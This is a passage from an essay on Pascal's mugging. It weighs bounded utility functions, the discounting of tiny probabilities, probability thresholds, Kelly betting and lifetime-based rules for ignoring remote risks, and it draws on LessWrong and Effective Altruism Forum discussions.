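If he now says that no greater threat is conceivable, he is still wrong, because one more death always scores slightly more. But no threat can be more than about 0.1 per cent worse than his, so the limit claim is nearly true. It barely helps him, though, because it can raise the expected harm by at most that much. If a mugger made the limit claim without naming any number, she could take the harm to be about 10^15 units, whereas with unbounded utility she would have had no figure to use. Whether she paid would then depend only on how far she believed him.

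The claim to be the greatest threat one will ever face also loses most of its use. Once a victim has heard a threat of a trillion deaths, she has little reason to save her last five dollars for a larger one, whether or not she believes that no larger one will come.

### Where to put the limit

A limit of 10^15 is arbitrary. In the comments on Alice Blair's autumn 2025 defense of bounded utility, *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, one reader argued that no limit is satisfactory, because one low enough to matter in practice looks like indifference to the number of victims, and one as high as Yudkowsky's towers of threes would be indistinguishable from no limit. Blair answered that her own limit is well, but not wildly, above anything she hopes humanity will achieve, and that she wasn't offering practical advice.

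The reader's dilemma is easy to put into numbers. With five dollars as one unit and a death at five million dollars, each limit fixes both how improbable a threat must be before the victim can ignore it and how many deaths, counted in full, would reach the limit:

| Limit, in units | She can ignore any threat less probable than | Deaths that would reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 1 in 10^6 | 1 |
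| 10^9 | 1 in 10^9 | 1,000 |
| 10^15 | 1 in 10^15 | 1 billion |
| 10^30 | 1 in 10^30 | 10^24 |

To be safe from every mugger with less than one chance in a million of being genuine, a person with bounded utility would have to set the limit so low that no massacre counts as worse than a single death. With a limit of 10^30, she can care about the deaths of everyone alive almost in proportion to their number, but a mugger with one chance in 10^20 of being genuine can persuade her to hand over everything she owns. LessWrong users were already discussing muggings of people with bounded utilities in December 2012, when a user called Benya posted *Pascal's Mugging for bounded utility functions*.

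A commenter on *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging*, a survey of remedies that a user called MattAlexander posted on LessWrong in October 2025, proposed a less arbitrary limit. The commenter suggested that people's utilities shouldn't span a wider range than their probabilities can, and that a person's probabilities can't sensibly fall much below 2^−*n* after she has taken in *n* bits of evidence. This gives a reason for having a limit, but the limit is too high to help much against a mugger. With the 3 × 10^15 bits that Yudkowsky allowed for a century of experience, it would be around 10^(9 × 10^14) units, and the chance that a mugger is telling the truth is greater than one in that number.

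### The victims near the limit

The more natural objection is that additional people eventually count for almost nothing. On the scale with a limit of 10^15, the first billion deaths contribute half of all possible badness, and the eighth billion contribute only about 1/36 as much as the first.

A commenter on *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* turned this complaint into a puzzle. Omega offers someone two buttons. One cures 1,000,001 people of terminal cancer, and the other cures 1,000,000 and gives the presser a dollar. If the extra person hardly counts, the presser will take the dollar. Another commenter replied that this misapplies the limit, which should be applied only after adding up everything at full value, including the dollar. Squeezing the totals into a limited range keeps them in the same order, so the extra person still outweighs the dollar, and the limit affects only choices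 involving chance.

That resolves the problem with the buttons, but choices involving chance can be just as bad. Suppose a fair coin decides whether 10^15 people die or nobody does. Before the toss, the victim can spend five dollars on a device that will spare 900,000 of them if the toss goes badly. With that many deaths, each one adds about a millionth of a unit, so sparing 900,000 people is worth 0.9 units. If the toss goes well, she will have wasted one unit. Since the two outcomes are equally likely, on her scale she should keep the five dollars.

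*Humanizing Expected Value*, another post from autumn 2025, suggests looking at such choices from the point of view of the people who might be saved. In its example, five million people have a fatal disease. Someone can become a doctor and save 500 of them, or become a researcher with a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a cure for all of them. Many people would choose to be a doctor. But each patient has a 0.01 per cent chance of being saved by the doctor and a 0.1 per cent chance of being saved by the researcher, so every patient should hope the person chooses research.

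The same numbers create a problem for bounded utility if we use them to describe a threat. Suppose that either 500 of the five million people, chosen at random, will certainly die, or there is a 0.1 per cent chance that all of them will. Everyone is ten times safer under the first arrangement. But if the badness of *N* deaths is 1,000 × *N* / (*N* + 1,000), the first arrangement has an expected badness of about 333 and the second about 1, so someone using this scale would choose the second for everyone. With the limit at 10^15, they would choose the first for five million people. If we enlarge the population and the death tolls in proportion, however, they would choose the second once the population passes about nine billion.

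The abstract of a philosophy talk at the Australian National University states the general result. Bounded utilities conflict with Ex Ante Pareto when combined with a theory such as total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's well-being. Ex Ante Pareto is roughly the principle that an option is better if it gives everyone better prospects. This seems to me the most serious objection, because it doesn't depend on numbers that nobody can picture, and the people the decision-maker is trying to protect would all reject her choice.

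### Reasons for having a limit

Even if a limit on utility worked perfectly, a person who cares about every death equally can't stop doing so just because the arithmetic gives awkward results. Defenders of bounded utility therefore need reasons for it that don't depend on Pascal's mugging.

Blair's first reason in *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* is a proof by the philosopher Vann McGee, published in 1999, that a bookmaker can exploit anyone with unbounded utilities. A version with a coin shows how it works. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, and the bookmaker offers these bets in units of utility:

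| Bet | She loses | She gains | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if the first toss is heads | 3 if the first tails comes on toss 1 | ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1 |
| 2 | 4 if it comes on toss 1 | 12 if it comes on toss 2 | ¼ × 12 − ½ × 4 = 1 |
| 3 | 12 if it comes on toss 2 | 32 if it comes on toss 3 | ⅛ × 32 − ¼ × 12 = 1 |
| 4 | 32 if it comes on toss 3 | 80 if it comes on toss 4 | 1/16 × 80 − ⅛ × 32 = 1 |

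The bets continue this way forever. Each is worth taking, but a woman who takes them all loses exactly one unit however the coin lands. If the first tails comes on toss 3, for example, she loses 1 on the first bet, gains 32 on the third and loses 32 on the fourth. A limit on utility protects her because the prizes have to keep growing. If no good is worth more than 10^15 units, the bookmaker can't offer the forty-fifth bet.

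McGee concedes that nobody has time for infinitely many bets, but he thinks it would be surprising if rationality depended on that. A commenter compared his argument to the sum −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 and so on, which seems to be plus or minus infinity depending on how one groups the terms. Mathematicians accept that some sums don't converge, rather than concluding that there must be a largest whole number. The comparison is fair, but the woman still has no advice about the bets.

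Blair's other reason is introspective. When she imagines a utopia and tries to improve it, each change seems to matter less than the last, as if she were approaching an optimum. Someone who cared only about the number of paper clips wouldn't experience this, because each extra clip would matter as much as the last. A commenter wondered whether the effect only reflects how people get used to pleasures. He also found the case for a limit particularly doubtful on the negative side, which is the side that matters for threats. Blair didn't say she shared this doubt. Another commenter feared that anyone who got close to the maximum would care less and less about each new thing and end in a jaded torpor, which he called "utility death".

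A different defence starts from Savage's approach, on which a utility function summarizes a person's choices among gambles. If a woman follows expected utility and would refuse to spend five dollars to avert a 10^−15 chance of harm, however severe the harm, then no harm is more than 10^15 times as bad to her as losing five dollars. This limit follows from her refusals, so she hasn't picked it for convenience.

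But her refusals reveal a limit on value only if she follows expected utility. A commenter on Blair's post asked why someone couldn't value a certainty of saving a billion lives a thousand times as much as a certainty of saving a million, and still give practically no weight to a one-in-a-million chance of saving the billion. Such a person puts no limit on value, but departs from expected utility when probabilities are small.

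### Treating small probabilities as zero

In 1714, a year after his letter about the St Petersburg game, Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton revived the idea in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) and named it Nicolausian discounting. One sets every sufficiently small probability to zero and then maximizes expected utility as usual.

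With a threshold of one in a million, the St Petersburg game is worth 19 dollars. The first heads has a one in 524,288 chance of coming on the nineteenth toss and a one in 1,048,576 chance of coming on the twentieth, so prizes from the twentieth toss onward are ignored. That leaves nineteen possible prizes, each contributing one dollar to the expected value.

Barrington (2022) notes in *Deontological decision theory* that a rule for ignoring very small probabilities also helps absolutist moral theories, which forbid certain acts whatever the benefits. If it is always wrong to kill an innocent person, and every car journey has some chance of killing one, an absolutist who counts every chance would have to avoid all car journeys.

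The rule works very differently against a mugger than a limit on utility does. If the threshold is one in a billion, a threat with a probability of 10^−20 counts for nothing, even if the mugger names 3^^^^3 deaths. But a threat with a probability of 10^−6 counts in full. If the victim's utilities are unbounded, the mugger can then demand anything by naming a large enough harm, as long as the probability stays above the threshold.

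On the earlier figures, the claim that this is the greatest threat she will ever face made a deadly threat about 1.09 times as probable. If she had put the threat's probability at 0.95 in a billion, the claim would raise it to about 1.04 in a billion, and she would go from ignoring the mugger to giving him everything she has. For almost any other starting probability, the claim would not change her decision.

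### Choosing a threshold

*Thresholds for Pascal's mugging* covers how small a probability must be before it can be ignored, and finds no agreement. The lowest-effort answer it lists is to go by what feels paranoid, which might put the threshold at 10 per cent, with an exception for seat belts. A commenter on *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* used one in ten billion, reasoning that at least one of roughly ten billion people must be completely deluded about reality and that he couldn't rule out being that person.

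The survey also covers a more principled suggestion from Tarsney. We don't know how much value the world will contain apart from what our choices add. When that background uncertainty is wide enough, adding a tiny chance of a vast payoff may no longer make one option stochastically dominate another, and then we may ignore the chance. The threshold probability depends on how wide the uncertainty is compared with the value of the safe option, and Tarsney has suggested about one in a billion for practical purposes. But the argument only makes ignoring the chance permissible, not required. It also doesn't apply to someone who cares about the difference she makes rather than the total value.

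Another suggestion in the survey's comments was to treat the mugging as a bet and use the Kelly criterion, a formula for making one's wealth grow as fast as possible over repeated bets. If a bet pays *k* times the stake with probability *p* and otherwise loses it, one should stake this fraction of one's wealth:

*p* − (1 − *p*) / *k*

However large *k* is, this is never more than *p*, so a mugger with one chance in a trillion of keeping his promise can get at most a trillionth of his victim's money.

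A second commenter showed that the Kelly criterion, which measures losses by the logarithm of wealth, does not protect against threats. In her example, a self-proclaimed god demands 90 per cent of her wealth and will otherwise take all but a googolplexth of it. Paying lowers the base-10 logarithm of her wealth by 1, while the threatened loss would lower it by 10^100. Even if the threat has only one chance in a trillion of being carried out, refusing has an expected loss of 10^88, so by this criterion she should pay. The logarithm grows slowly as wealth increases but falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so the criterion gives little weight to huge promised gains but unlimited weight to threatened losses.

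### Cutting a risk into pieces

Any threshold is arbitrary, but a deeper problem is that whether a risk falls below it depends on the period over which the risk is measured. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on Pascal's mugging gives the example of a 1 in 100 risk of an existential catastrophe per century. A century has about 52.6 million minutes, so the same risk is about 1 in 5.2 billion per minute. With a threshold of one in a billion, a person should worry about the catastrophe if they measure the risk per century but ignore it if they measure it per minute.

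A commenter on *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* made the same objection using the example of a million diseases. If eating badly adds a one-in-a-million chance of each, someone who considers them one at a time may dismiss them all, although her chance of catching at least one is about 63 per cent if they are independent. Similarly, each order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about one in 8 × 10^67, so a rule that ignored probabilities that small would dismiss every order, even though one of them must occur.

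The natural fix is to add up the probabilities of outcomes before applying the threshold. For each level of harm, she could ask how likely it is that something at least that bad will happen. The million diseases are about equally bad, so their probabilities are added together. Hardly any other outcomes are as bad as 3^^^^3 deaths, so the probability of harm at that level stays below the threshold. If she instead added up the probabilities of all bad outcomes, the mugger's threat would count along with the car crashes.

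This handles different outcomes of one choice, but not a series of choices. A driver who decides on every journey whether to fasten her seat belt faces a tiny risk each time. To count the risk properly, she has to consider all her journeys together, and for that she needs to know how far ahead to look.

### A lifetime of bets

Kaj Sotala's answer in *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* was to consider a lifetime of bets. He argued that using expected utility for a single bet makes sense because people make many bets, and their average result approaches the expected one. That justification fails if the bet will almost certainly never pay off. If someone has one chance in 10^21 of winning each bet and makes one every second for 60 years, she will make about 1.9 billion bets, and the chance that she never wins is still 0.999999999998.

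Sotala therefore proposed ignoring a probability if one would expect the event to happen less than once in all the similar deals one could make in a lifetime. He illustrated the rule with a life of 1,000 units of time and three ways of spending it:

| Action | Time it takes | Chance of success | Expected successes in a lifetime | Expected utility per attempt | Total that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
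| A | 1 | 1 in 3 | 333 | 2 | 2,000 |
| B | 3 | 1 in 10^14 | about 3 × 10^−12 | 10^(Graham's number) | 0 |
| C | 5 | 1 in 100 | 2 | 20 | 4,000 |

Graham's number is far larger than 3^^^^3, but action B would almost certainly fail, so the rule gives the chance of its success no weight and recommends C.

Sotala admitted that a threshold of one expected event was probably too high, since most people don't expect even one serious car crash but should still wear seat belts. He considered lowering it to, say, 0.001 for cautious people, but had no principle for choosing the figure. One reader replied that crashes, fires and other dangers might together be likely enough to count, even if no single one of them was.

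The rule also produces a sudden jump. If people live for 80 years, they should ignore a nearly infinite harm that occurs on average every 80.01 years, but devote their lives to preventing one that occurs every 79.99 years. A commenter considered phasing in the weight, but saw that with a large enough harm this would only move the jump from 80 years to perhaps 8,000. He feared that only something like a limit on utility would remove it.

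People who ignored small probabilities would also be easy to exploit. The first critic proposed an "Inverse Lottery" in which 10,000 people take tickets. One of them must pay 20,000 dollars, and the others receive a dollar each. Anyone who treats a 1 in 10,000 chance as zero would regard the ticket as a free dollar. The organizer pays out 9,999 dollars, collects 20,000 and keeps 10,001.

Another commenter argued that a person should choose the probability threshold that gives her the best median outcome, because heeding ordinary small risks will probably leave her better off by the end of her life, while paying muggers almost certainly won't. But medians are a poor guide to disasters. A woman with a 40 per cent chance of losing her home at some point has a median outcome in which she keeps it, yet she would be wise to insure it.

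It also isn't clear why the lifetime should be hers. *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging* points out that an unselfish person may want people to make bets that pay off only after many generations. One could extend the period to the lifespan of the universe, but the survey asks why someone who thinks there may be other universes should stop there.

### Small risks that are not muggings

People sometimes call any argument from high stakes a Pascal's mugging, even when the probability isn't especially small. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry, this is a mistake, and work on existential risks is comparable to voting, a more ordinary action that is unlikely to make a difference.

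Seat belts and fire insurance are worthwhile even without vast stakes. If a fire would cost 300,000 dollars and has one chance in 3,000 of happening this year, the expected loss is 100 dollars, and any reasonable limit on utility leaves that figure unchanged. Insurers can also estimate the chance of a fire from records of past fires. A mugger's victim has no similar records about wizards, so her estimate of one in a trillion could easily be wrong by a factor of a trillion.

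In the comments on *Humanizing Expected Value*, a reader asked where ordinary long shots end and muggings begin. A 0.1 per cent chance of saving five million people has the same expected value as a 0.0000001 per cent chance of saving five trillion, but the second sounds much more like a mugging. Another reader suggested drawing the line where the main question becomes "are your numbers actually right".

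The same probability can be credible in one case and suspect in another, depending on how someone arrived at it. *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging* describes a birthday lottery ticket with a one in 10 million chance of winning 50 million dollars, so its expected value is five dollars. Anyone who knows how many tickets there are can check those odds. If a stranger promised 50 million dollars tomorrow in return for five today, his victim might also put the chance at one in 10 million, but she would be expressing disbelief rather than reporting a count.

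A rule that ignored every poorly supported probability would go too far, however. The survey objects that it would lead people to neglect whole classes of dangers for which good evidence is hard to get. The physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere had no record of previous atomic bombs to consult, but they could investigate the mechanism and do a calculation instead of guessing.
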